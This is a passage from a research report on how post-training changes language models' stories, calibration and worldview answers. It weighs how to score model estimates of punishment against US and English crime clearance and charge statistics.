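| Neutral | 28.7% | 13.2% | 35.0% | 43.1% | 45.1% |
| Variation in style (human = 1) | 1.00 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

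Post-training made the stories more even, more neutral and more alike. Most of the change had happened by the DPO stage, and reinforcement learning added little. The stories changed in the same direction at all four cuts.

The base model's figures need to be read with some caution. Its continuations averaged 498 words in 12 sentences, or about 41 words per sentence, compared with about 16 for the human ones. Li and colleagues also set the sampling randomness fairly high, so some of this text was probably not ordinary prose. The high conflict figure is also specific to *The New Yorker*. On Tell Me a Story, 12.2% of the base model's sentences expressed conflict, compared with 11.2% for people and 5.9% for the final checkpoint. On StoryStar, the figures were 9.7%, 9.9% and 5.2%. The evidence that post-training roughly halves conflict is therefore stronger than the evidence that base models write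 far too much of it.

"Conflict" here means anger, annoyance, disapproval and disgust, the emotions a reader would expect when the burglar's sister finds the laptop. If a chat model writes half as many sentences expressing these emotions, its characters may confront wrongdoers less often or more calmly. The measure is even weaker evidence about formal punishment, because a story can include an arrest without any angry sentences.

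### What the instruction did

For the interface control, Li and colleagues put the continuation instruction in front of the story as plain text and gave both to the base model. They recalculated everything on matched stories, so the figures for *The New Yorker* differ slightly from those above, and the variation in style differs a lot:

| Measure | Base, story only | Base with instruction | SFT | RLVR |
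| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unevenness of topic | 0.093 | 0.100 | 0.086 | 0.079 |
| Conflict, surprise and curiosity | 79.0% | 68.9% | 36.5% | 20.7% |
| Neutral | 13.3% | 18.8% | 35.0% | 45.1% |
| Variation in style (human = 1) | 3.02 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.37 |

The instruction accounts for about 10 points of the 58-point fall in emotional sentences and almost nine tenths of the fall in stylistic variation. It moved the unevenness of topic the other way, towards the human level. It barely changed anything on the two smaller collections. A researcher who compared only the first and last columns would have been about right on emotion but badly wrong on style. Nobody knows whether results for punishment would be more like those for emotion or those for style.

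The instruction is a particular concern when measuring punishment because it called for each story to be continued "to its conclusion" in a given number of words, while nothing prompted a base model given only the story to finish it. The instruction would therefore reduce the number of unresolved endings, whatever the model expects to happen to burglars. The control also left out the chat template's special markers, so the apparent effect of training still includes any effect of those markers.

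Comparisons between the later checkpoints avoid both problems. With the same instruction and template, the share of emotional sentences fell from 36.5% after SFT to 20.7% after RLVR. Variation in style among the five continuations of a single opening also fell, from 0.83 of the base level after SFT to 0.37 after DPO. If plots narrow in the same way, 200 endings from a chat model contain less information than 200 from its SFT checkpoint, probably because of DPO.

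The final checkpoint also responded less to the kind of story it was continuing. Conflict, surprise and curiosity made up 41% of human sentences in *The New Yorker*, 27% in Tell Me a Story and 23% in StoryStar. In the final checkpoint's continuations, the figures were 21%, 20% and 17%. A chat model may therefore give the burglar a similar ending whether the opening reads like literary fiction or an amateur thriller, while a base model follows the genre.

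Li and colleagues ran a simpler version, comparing only the base and chat models of Qwen2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The chat model wrote fewer emotional sentences than the base model in all nine combinations of model and collection. On *The New Yorker*, the three chat models ended within about two points of the human level, whereas OLMo fell to half of it. On the other two collections, the Llama chat model still wrote more than twice as many emotional sentences as people did. Chat models thus seem to be commonly less emotional than their base models, but falling below the human level may be mostly an OLMo result.

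### Using the same design for punishment

*Narrative Flattening* did not code what happens to wrongdoers, but its design would suit the question well. A researcher would select stories in which a character does something wrong, cut each one after the wrongdoing but before any consequence, and use the original ending as the human comparison. Cutting every story at a fixed percentage wouldn't work, because the wrongdoing may not have happened by 40% and the consequences may have begun by 90%. Every checkpoint, including the base model, should get the same instruction, once with a request to finish the story and once without. Labellers would then code the endings without knowing their source.

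Finding enough stories could be difficult. If a fifth of the Tell Me a Story collection involved a suitable wrong, there would be 46 stories to use, and the human punishment rate would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Extra samples from the models wouldn't reduce this error, since each story has only one original ending. *The New Yorker* has many more stories, but copyright limits their use, and Li and colleagues did not release the continuations.

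### Probabilities from census records

Fiction has no correct arrest rate, so it can't show whether base or chat models give more accurate probabilities. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, tested accuracy with US census records. They gave a model a real person's age, sex and other recorded details and asked, for example, whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. People with the same details can have different incomes, so the right answer is usually a probability well away from 0% and 100%. The burglary is similar, because two break-ins that look identical in a police report can end differently.

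They tested 17 models on five such questions and took the probabilities of the answers "A" and "B". A model is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the people it gives a 30% chance of earning that much actually do. The probabilities ranked people well but were badly calibrated. Base models overstated the uncertainty, while chat models were far too sure of their answers.

When Cruz and colleagues asked for a numerical probability instead, the chat models were much better calibrated, although slightly worse at ranking people. Post-training generally made calibration worse for multiple-choice answers and better for stated numbers. So the effect of post-training on the accuracy of a model's expectations depends on how researchers measure them.

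In an invented example, 14 of 100 similar burglaries lead to an arrest. A base model might give "arrested" a probability of 35%, while a chat model might give it 2% but state 12% when asked for a number. Comparing 35% with 2% would suggest that post-training makes a model expect less punishment, when it has only made the multiple-choice probabilities more extreme. For a crime that police usually solve, the same change would look like a rise in expected punishment.

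These results are dated, since the models are from 2024 or earlier. Smolin and Wilder's more recent work also favours stated numbers, at least for strong models. The older results are still a reason not to compare base and chat models on answer probabilities alone, though chat models' log probabilities remain useful for ranking sentences by plausibility.

### Questionnaires about the world

A belief about whether the world is safe or good is more general than expecting a burglar to be caught, but the two could be related. Lopez-Sola and colleagues used a psychology questionnaire with 18 statements, such as "On the whole, the world is a dangerous place." Each reply scores from 0 to 5, and the scores combine into four scales: Good, Safe, Enticing (interesting and beautiful) and Alive (having purpose or intention).

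The base model of Llama 3.1 70B scored within the human range on Good, Safe and Alive, and just below it on Enticing. The chat model made from the same weights scored significantly lower than the base model on Good, Safe and Alive, and below the human range on all three. The two models didn't differ on Enticing.

The chat model answered through its chat template, while the base model received each statement in a plain transcript between a user and an assistant. The study did not control for this difference in interface. The base model's replies varied more, so Lopez-Sola and colleagues collected 20 sets from it and 10 from the chat model. Collecting more sets makes the average more precise, but it doesn't correct for replies that have nothing to do with the question.

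Such replies would push the base model towards the middle of the scale, which is close to where people are. Three of the six Safe statements say that the world is safe and three say the opposite, so a model that answers at random, or gives the same reply every time, scores 2.5 on average. The human average is 2.88, and the range within one standard deviation runs from 1.97 to 3.79. Suppose that both versions of a model have the same underlying score of 1.5, but the base model answers at random 60% of the time. Its score would be

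0.6 × 2.5 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 2.1

That score is inside the human range, while the chat model's 1.5 is well below it, even though the two models have the same outlook. The 60% is hypothetical, but the concern is realistic, because in a separate safety test by Lopez-Sola and colleagues, 30% of the base model's apparently safe replies were incoherent, compared with under 5% of the chat model's. Random answers can't explain all of the base model's results, because they would score slightly below the human range on Good, and the base model scored inside it. Adding a few statements with obvious answers would show how much of the base model's score is noise.

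None of the 18 statements is about justice. Lopez-Sola and colleagues asked about justice in a second survey, but they gave it only to eight chat models and not to the Llama pair, so it can't show what post-training changed. The eight agreed that political and economic systems are unfair and concentrate power and resources. That doesn't settle what they expect to happen to wrongdoers, since a model with this view might well expect the police to catch a poor burglar and let a rich embezzler go. They also asked the models whether the response to serious wrongdoing should aim at reform or at proportional punishment, but this concerns what should happen rather than what the models expect to happen.

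### Training a model on a different social world

The Llama comparison can't show which part of post-training lowered the scores. Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest that a model trained to anticipate harm in requests may come to represent the world as less safe. Kumar and colleagues tested a related idea by changing what a model reads about people.

Four sets of training documents share the same 1,625 scenarios of people using AI assistants but give the users different main motives: helping others, exploiting others, pursuing their own legitimate goals, or just finishing the task. In one set, for example, researchers have an assistant review a field so that others can understand it, and in another they do it to hide contrary evidence and mislead funders. Separate copies of Qwen3 32B, a chat model, were each trained on about 12,000 documents from one set.

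Kumar and colleagues then used a longer, 99-statement version of the same questionnaire. Documents about helpful users raised the Good and Safe scores above the original model's, and documents about exploitative users lowered them. The same pattern appeared in the chat version of OLMo 3.1 32B, which scored 2.5 on Safe after the helpful documents and 1.4 after the exploitative ones. All the copies started from the same chat model and answered through the same interface, so the interface can't explain these differences.

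The experiment makes Lopez-Sola and colleagues' explanation more plausible, since it shows that descriptions of people misusing AI can make a model's answers about the whole world more negative. Beliefs about users shifted even when exploitative documents made up only 1% of the training text. But ordinary safety training mostly teaches a model how to respond, whereas these documents stated outright that exploitation is the main reason people use AI, so the mechanism may be different. Good and Safe also don't measure whether people get what they deserve. A model that came to see people as more exploitative could expect them to be punished more often, less often or as often as before.

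One of the other tests comes closer to measuring punishment. The model had $10 and could send some of it to another player, who received three times the amount sent and could return a share. After ten exchanges in which the other player had returned little, the Qwen model trained on exploitative users sent an average of $0.08, compared with $7.19 when a random device with the same record decided how much to return. The risk of losing money can't easily explain that gap, because the record was the same in both cases. The model may have been penalising the person, or it may have expected a person to behave worse than the record suggested. Even if it was penalising the person, that would show only its own readiness to punish, not whether it expects wrongdoing to be punished.

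### Bleak answers and tidy stories

These results seem to conflict with the studies of chat-model fiction, which found that stories tend to end in acceptance or reconciliation. If post-training makes the world look less safe and less good, we would expect chat models to write less gentle stories.

Part of the conflict comes from calling the stories positive. *Narrative Flattening* found that 5.6% of sentences in the final OLMo checkpoint's *New Yorker* continuations expressed warmth, slightly less than the 6.4% in the human ones. Sadness and loss were more common than in the human text (10.9% against 8.6%), as were fear and nervousness (10.3% against 8.0%). Anger and surprise had fallen. These stories are muted rather than cheerful, which makes them more consistent with bleak questionnaire answers.

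The tasks also differ, since a story need not reflect its writer's view of the world. Kumar and colleagues found a similar gap between a model's answers about people and its treatment of them. The Qwen model trained on exploitative users scored lower than the original model on a trust questionnaire but sent more money to strangers. The gap isn't general, since OLMo didn't show it.

The way assistants answer questions could explain some of the bleakness. One of the Safe statements is "Most things and situations are harmless and totally safe", which a careful assistant will reject because it is literally false. The Alive scale includes the idea that everything happens for a reason, and an assistant that sticks to scientific evidence will score low on that too. The Enticing statements are mostly about beauty and interest, where an assistant has less reason to object, and the Llama pair didn't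 differ on that scale. Lopez-Sola and colleagues reworded the statements and got nearly the same scores from the eight chat models, but the new versions make equally sweeping claims, so their result doesn't rule out this explanation.

The same habit would affect questions about crime. Most burglaries go unsolved, so a chat model that disagrees with "Burglars get caught" may look pessimistic when it is only being accurate. Asking how many of 100 burglaries lead to an arrest avoids the problem.

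The evidence that post-training causes chat models' bleak outlook comes from one pair of models. As a group, the eight chat models scored below the human average on all four scales, but Claude Opus 5 scored close to that average on Good, Safe and Enticing, so post-training doesn't always produce a bleak outlook. Lopez-Sola and colleagues also cite work on smaller Llama and Gemma models in which removing the internal direction associated with refusals moved the models' answers closer to people's. This supports the idea that safety training is involved, though the work concerns beliefs in general rather than expectations of punishment.

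Nobody appears to have given the questionnaire and the stories to the same base and chat models, but OLMo would make this fairly easy. The chat model that Kumar and colleagues trained further is the last of Li and colleagues' four checkpoints, and the other three are public. A researcher could give all four the 18 statements, the burglary openings and the question about 100 burglaries, with an interface control for the base model. If the Safe score falls at the same stage that anger disappears from the stories, one part of the training may cause both changes. If it falls while the estimated number of arrests stays the same, the fall has little to do with punishment.

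## Scoring expectations against crime statistics

Whether "14 in 100" is a good answer to the burglary question depends on which official figure we compare it with, and several look suitable. The closest American figure is the clearance rate, which the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026) puts at 47.4% for reported violent crimes and 17.4% for reported property crimes.

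### What a clearance counts

Police can clear an offence by arrest or by "exceptional means", under rules set out in *DC Index Violent Crime categories and non-fatal shootings*, a page by Washington's Metropolitan Police Department. To clear a burglary by arrest, police must arrest someone, charge that person and hand the case to a court. To clear it by exceptional means, they must know who the offender is and where he is, have enough evidence to charge him, and be unable to arrest him for a reason outside their control. For example, the offender may have died or the victim may refuse to cooperate. If our burglar crashed his car and died on the way home, police could clear the burglary although nobody had punished him.

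Some cleared cases end without a conviction because prosecutors drop them or courts acquit the defendants. OpenCrime's *Crime Clearance Rates*, a summary on a data website, estimates that 30 to 35% of reported murders lead to a conviction, while police clear about half. It puts conviction rates for property crime in single digits. These figures are rough and the source is weak, but conviction rates are clearly lower than clearance rates.

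The rate also describes offences, not offenders. If two men burgle a house and police arrest one, they have cleared the burglary. If they arrest one man for twenty burglaries, they may clear all twenty. The FBI estimates that police made 413,991 arrests for violent crime in 2025, well below the 508,840 violent crimes they cleared.

The FBI's summary gives only the two totals, so clearance rates for individual offences must come from other sources. The crime analyst Jeff Asher puts the 2025 murder clearance rate at 66.5%, using the FBI's monthly data (Asher, 2026, *Murders in 2025 Were Likely Solved at the Highest Rate This Century*). A news report, *Baltimore Police's 2025 Clearance Rates Beat National Averages*, gives a national rate of 27.6% for robbery in an earlier year. OpenCrime gives a rate of about 14% for burglary.

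That figure is probably a little low for 2025. In a later post, Asher (2026) reports that the clearance rate for burglary was the highest in decades. The clearance rate for all property crime was 15.9% in 2024, according to the R Street Institute's *Crime is falling, officials say*. If the clearance rate for burglary rose in the same proportion, it would now be about 15%. The calculations below use 14%.

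### Charge rates in England and Wales

The examples in this report have mentioned pounds and a constable, so an English figure may suit the burglar better. The Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026) gives the share of recorded offences that had led to a charge or court summons by the end of the year:

| Offence | Year to March 2025 | Year to March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
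| Homicide | 55.9% | 61.5% |
| Shoplifting | 18.5% | 23.2% |
| Robbery | 7.5% | 10.5% |
| Home burglary | 5.5% | 5.9% |
| Rape | 2.8% | 3.4% |
| Vehicle offences | 2.4% | 2.8% |

The American figure of 14% and the English figure of 5.9% count different outcomes, so they don't show that American police catch burglars more than twice as often. The English figure covers only charges and summonses. The technical annex to the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales* lists separate outcomes for an offender who has died and for a victim who doesn't support action against a named suspect. American police could clear some of those cases by exceptional means. Under the annex's rules, a charge counts even if a court later acquits the suspect, so the English figure isn't a conviction rate.

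The two countries also handle time differently. The Home Office follows the offences recorded in one year and counts those that have led to a charge so far. The FBI counts all clearances made in a year, as it explains in a note on its 2005 figures (FBI's *Table 25, Data Declaration*), so an arrest this year for a burglary last year raises this year's rate. The choice of method can change the rate a lot. For 2024, the New York City Council gives a burglary clearance rate of 33% counting only complaints made and cleared in the same quarter, and 43% counting every complaint cleared in the quarter. For murder, the figures are 46% and 82%.

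A charge rate also leaves out milder formal sanctions, such as cautions. This makes little difference for crimes with victims, of which 7.3% led to a charge and another 2.6% to an out-of-court outcome. For drug offences, the charge rate was 20.4%, but 56.4% ended in some kind of sanction. If a researcher asked a model whether a drug user will be "punished" and scored the answer against the charge rate, even an accurate answer would therefore appear to overestimate punishment.

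### From the burglary to the conviction

All these rates leave out burglaries that the police never hear about. A large US survey asks people about crimes they have experienced, whether or not they told the police. Tapp and Coen (2025) report in *Criminal Victimization, 2024* that the police learned of 40.7% of burglaries, 30.5% of all property crimes and 75.0% of motor vehicle thefts in 2024.

The chance that a burglary ends in a conviction is a product of conditional probabilities:

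P(conviction) = P(reported) × P(cleared | reported) × P(charged | cleared) × P(convicted | charged)

This is how it works out for 1,000 burglaries, with invented figures for the last two steps:

| Stage | Share that get this far from the stage before | Burglaries left | Share of reported burglaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The burglary happens | | 1,000 | |
| Police hear about it | 40.7% | 407 | 100% |
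| Police clear it | 14% | 57 | 14% |
| Someone faces a charge | 90% (invented) | 51 | 12.6% |
| A court convicts | 60% (invented) | 31 | 7.6% |

A model that answers 14 is therefore right about burglaries that the owner reports, but its answer is about two and a half times the clearance rate for all burglaries, which is 5.7%. This calculation assumes that police record every burglary they hear about and never clear one they haven't heard about.

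It also combines a survey of households with an FBI count that includes break-ins at shops and offices. In England and Wales, the charge rate was 9.0% for non-residential burglary and 5.0% for residential burglary. If the American pattern is similar, 14% is too high for residential burglary.

The same problem is worse for property crime as a whole. Multiplying the 30.5% reporting rate by the 17.4% clearance rate gives 5.3%, but the clearance rate includes shoplifting, which the household survey doesn't cover. Shop staff often catch the thief on the spot, and the English charge rate was 23.2% for shoplifting but only 2.8% for other theft, so 5.3% is probably too high for theft from a household. The R Street Institute combines a reporting rate of about 30% with the 2024 clearance rate of 15.9%, which gives 4.8%. It describes the clearances as arrests, although some cases were cleared by exceptional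 means.

Even the number of burglaries is uncertain. In 2024, half of the survey's sample answered its old questionnaire and the other half answered the new one. The old questionnaire produced an estimate of 13.1 million property crimes, while *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (Truman and Tapp, 2026) reports 18.4 million from the new one. About 1.4 million of the difference is vandalism, which the old total left out. The estimate for burglary, including break-ins without theft, was 1.61 million with the old questionnaire and 1.87 million with the new one.

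Asher (2026), in *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out*, notes that the increase was generally larger for crimes that people often don't report. If police heard about none of the extra burglaries, the reporting rate would fall from 40.7% to 35.1%, and the chance that police clear a burglary would fall from 5.7% to 4.9%. A new questionnaire could therefore change the right answer by up to 0.8 percentage points without any change in what burglars or police do.

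### Measuring the error for one crime

The obvious way to score an estimate is to subtract the official rate. But 10 percentage points is a small error if the truth is 50% and a huge one if it is 4%. Log odds deal with this better. The log odds of a probability *p* are

logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

and the error is

error = logit(estimate) − logit(official rate)

A positive error means the model expects too much punishment. An error of 0.69 means the estimated odds are double the real ones, and an error of −0.69 means they are half. Estimating 60% when the truth is 50% gives an error of 0.41, while estimating 14% when the truth is 4% gives 1.36.

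These are the errors for the invented burglary results from earlier sections:

| Result | Log odds | Error if the rate is 14% | Error if the rate is 5.7% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 67%, from two endings | 0.71 | 2.52 | 3.51 |
| 38%, after subtracting a baseline | −0.49 | 1.33 | 2.32 |
| 14%, from the direct question | −1.82 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 79%, from resolved stories | 1.32 | 3.14 | 4.13 |

The column to use depends on the wording. If the direct question specified that the owner reported the burglary, the model's answer exactly matches the 14% rate that applies. The story opening doesn't specify whether anyone called the police, so 5.7% is a better benchmark for the other results. That is close to the English charge rate for home burglary, so setting the story in England would barely change the errors.

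Most of the 79% needs recoding before scoring, because it includes endings in which the man's sister throws him out. If police arrest him in 60 of the 200 stories, the arrest share is 30%, and the error against 5.7% falls from 4.13 to 1.96. In that case, more than half of the apparent bias came from comparing punishment of any kind with a police statistic, though leaving out the unresolved stories also contributed.

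The corrected figure of 38% isn't an estimate of how often police make an arrest, so its smaller error, compared with the uncorrected 67%, is not a reason to subtract a baseline.

Log odds are infinite at 0% and 100%, and a model that always writes the same ending will produce one or the other. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to both the number of stories with an arrest and the number without. If police arrest the man in none of 200 stories, the log odds become ln(0.5 / 200.5), or −5.99. Such a score depends mostly on the number of stories, so a researcher should report the raw counts as well.

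### Scoring across many crimes

One crime can't show whether a model knows that police solve more murders than burglaries. For that, the researcher collects estimates for many offences and fits a line:

logit(estimate for offence *i*) = *a* + *b* × logit(official rate for offence *i*) + error*ᵢ*

The slope *b* shows how strongly the model's estimates separate crimes that police often solve from those they rarely solve. At a slope of 1, the estimates differ between crimes as much as the real rates do. At 0, they don't follow the real rates at all, and above 1, they exaggerate the differences. The intercept *a* shows the bias for a crime whose official rate is 50%, since the log odds of 50% are zero. Few crimes have rates that high, so the average error is a better measure of overall bias.

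Here are some invented estimates from a model asked how many of 100 recorded offences lead to a charge in England and Wales, with the official rates for the latest year:

| Offence | Official rate | Estimate | Error in log odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Homicide | 61.5% | 75% | 0.63 |
| Shoplifting | 23.2% | 20% | −0.19 |
| Robbery | 10.5% | 30% | 1.30 |
| Home burglary | 5.9% | 14% | 0.95 |
| Vehicle offences | 2.8% | 12% | 1.55 |

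The average error is 0.85, so the model's odds of a charge are typically 2.3 times too high. The fitted line has an intercept of 0.35 and a slope of 0.73, so an official rate of 50% corresponds to an estimate of 59%, and a rate of 5% to an estimate of 14%. The model therefore overestimates the odds most for the crimes that police rarely solve.

However, five offences are far too few to estimate the slope reliably. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.10 to 1.36, and without homicide the slope drops to 0.33. A proper test would need dozens of offences, spread evenly between those that police rarely solve and those they usually solve. It should also report the average size of the errors regardless of sign, because large errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

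For continuation likelihoods, the slope against crime statistics is more useful than the level. If the same two endings follow every crime, subtracting a baseline changes the intercept but not the slope.

If people write four times as much about a solved crime as about an unsolved one, this reporting bias makes the odds of arrest in text four times too high, which adds 1.39 to the log odds for every crime. But if they write more about an unsolved murder than a solved one, the slope also falls. A slope well below 1 would be a sign of uneven reporting bias, though a model that knows little about crime would produce the same result.

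### Official rates that move

A model learns from text written over many years, during which the right answer may have changed. American police cleared about 50% of murders in 2021 and 2022 and about 66.5% in 2025, a difference of 0.69 in log odds. In England and Wales, the charge rate for crimes with victims fell from 11.1% in the year to March 2016 to 4.6% in the year to March 2022, a drop of 0.95 in log odds, then rose to 7.3%. A model that had learned the 2016 rate perfectly would look strongly biased towards punishment if scored against the 2022 rate. The prompt should therefore give a year and a country, and the researcher should score the answer against the matching figure.

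Some of these changes have little to do with an offender's risk of being caught. Asher suggests that the murder clearance rate rose partly because there were fewer murders. The FBI's method helps to explain why, since it divides all the murders cleared in a year, including older ones, by the number recorded that year. Suppose police clear half of all murders in the year they happen and another tenth the following year. With 100 murders every year, the rate is 60%. If murders then fall to 80, police clear 40 of the new ones and 10 of the old ones, so the rate rises to 62.5% even though no killer is more likely to be caught.

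Robbery in England and Wales is a clearer case. Its charge rate rose by 3 points in a year, to 10.5%, partly because the mix of recorded robberies changed. After the Home Office clarified in April 2025 when a theft from a shop counts as robbery, recorded robberies of businesses nearly doubled, from 15,546 to 29,669. These have a higher charge rate (18.7%) than robberies of individuals (6.2%). If the mix had stayed the same, the overall rate would have been just under 9%.

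Charge rates also rise after publication, as slow investigations finish. For homicides recorded in the year to March 2023, the rate was first published as 58.2% and is now 77.6%. For rapes recorded in the year to March 2025, it rose from 2.8% to 5.2% within a year, and a rape charge typically takes 438 days. The first published figure therefore understates how many crimes eventually lead to a charge, so a question about whether someone will be charged should include a time limit that matches the statistic.

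The survey figures are also noisy. The estimated share of robberies that police heard about jumped from 42.4% in 2023 to 73.4% in 2024. Only half of the usual sample answered the old questionnaire in 2024, and Asher, in *Deciphering The 2024 National Crime Victimization Survey*, thinks the smaller sample is the most likely reason for a similar jump in the reporting of serious violent crime as a whole. Reporting of property crime changed little, so the burglary figure is safer to use.

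### The average crime and the crime in the story

An official rate averages cases that may have little in common with the one in the prompt. "Residential burglary" in England and Wales combines homes, with a charge rate of 5.9%, and unconnected buildings such as sheds, with 2.4%. Our burglar broke into a house in the afternoon, which is a typical time. The FBI's figures show more burglaries between noon and 6 p.m. than in any other quarter of the day. But the house was empty, so there was no witness inside, and the story doesn't mention a camera. His real chance of arrest is probably below average, and a model that lowered its estimate for those reasons would be reasoning well but would get a worse score.

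One solution is to write a set of stories that matches the recorded crimes in its proportions of sheds, cameras and witnesses, and score only the average estimate. Another is to calculate a rate for each kind of case. The FBI's incident-based system records details such as the time, the property and any weapon, and the police forces that now use it serve 89.5% of the population covered by forces enrolled in the FBI's crime-reporting programme. These records would allow OpenEstimate's random-subgroup method to be used for crime.

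Many wrongs have no official rate of punishment. Police statistics don't record whether a burglar's sister threw him out, so for informal sanctions researchers have to rely on sources such as the daily surveys by Molho and colleagues. Victim surveys also miss wrongs that nobody notices. The 56.4% sanction rate for drug offences is high largely because police often discover the offence and the offender together. Its denominator excludes people who take drugs at home and never meet a police officer, so it is a very poor guide to their risk of punishment.

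### Tests that memory can't pass

A model whose training ended before July 2026 can't have memorised the figures released in July and August 2026, but they are a useful test only if the researcher also scores a forecast that repeats last year's figure. For home burglary in England and Wales, repeating 5.5% gives an error of 0.07, which is very hard to beat. For robbery, the error is 0.37, but much of the change in the rate came from how police recorded the crime. New national figures are therefore a good test only for offences whose rates move sharply for reasons other than police recording.

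Local clearance rates are a better test than national ones because they vary more and fewer people write about them. In the first quarter of 2025, the NYPD counted 3,113 burglary complaints and 1,192 clearances by arrest, a rate of 38%. A model that gives the national rate of 14% for New York would have an error of −1.34 in log-odds. New York's figures are well known, so a stricter test would use towns that rarely appear in the news.

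Official clearance rates are noisy in small towns. If police clear 6 of 40 burglaries, the rate is 15%, but its log odds have a standard error of about 0.44. Because such noise pulls the fitted slope towards zero, it alone could make a model seem unable to tell towns apart. Combining several years of data for each town would help, as would giving larger towns more weight.

### How well people do

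People are a natural standard of comparison, but not a high one. Kleck and colleagues interviewed residents and found almost no relation between punishment levels in a county and what its residents believed about them, so people's slope across places is close to zero. Their slope across crimes may still be above zero, since someone who has no idea what share of burglaries the local police solve may know that they solve a larger share of murders.

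Lochner (2007), in *Individual Perceptions of the Criminal Justice System*, used surveys that followed young American men over time. Men who offended and escaped arrest lowered their estimates of the chance of arrest, while those who were arrested raised them. Neighbourhood conditions made little difference. A language model has no experience of offending or arrest to learn from, so even if its average estimate matched the young men's, that estimate would have a different source.

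*Explaining Misperceptions of Crime* found that Americans readily corrected their beliefs about whether crime is rising when shown accurate figures, but less so when the figures came inside a typical crime news article. Whether crime is rising is a separate question from the risk of arrest. A model's training text contains both statistical tables and news articles. To see which has more influence on its answers, a researcher could put the burglary clearance rate in the prompt, once on its own and once in a news story about a burglar's arrest, and compare the model's estimates of the risk of arrest.

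Whether a model should match the official rates or public opinion depends on its use. Someone asking for advice about a stolen laptop needs the actual rate. A simulation of how residents respond to crime should reflect their beliefs, including the mistaken ones, so the researcher should replace the official rates in the regression with survey answers from the same population. A model with a slope of 1 across counties would be well suited to giving advice but would poorly simulate the people Kleck and colleagues interviewed.
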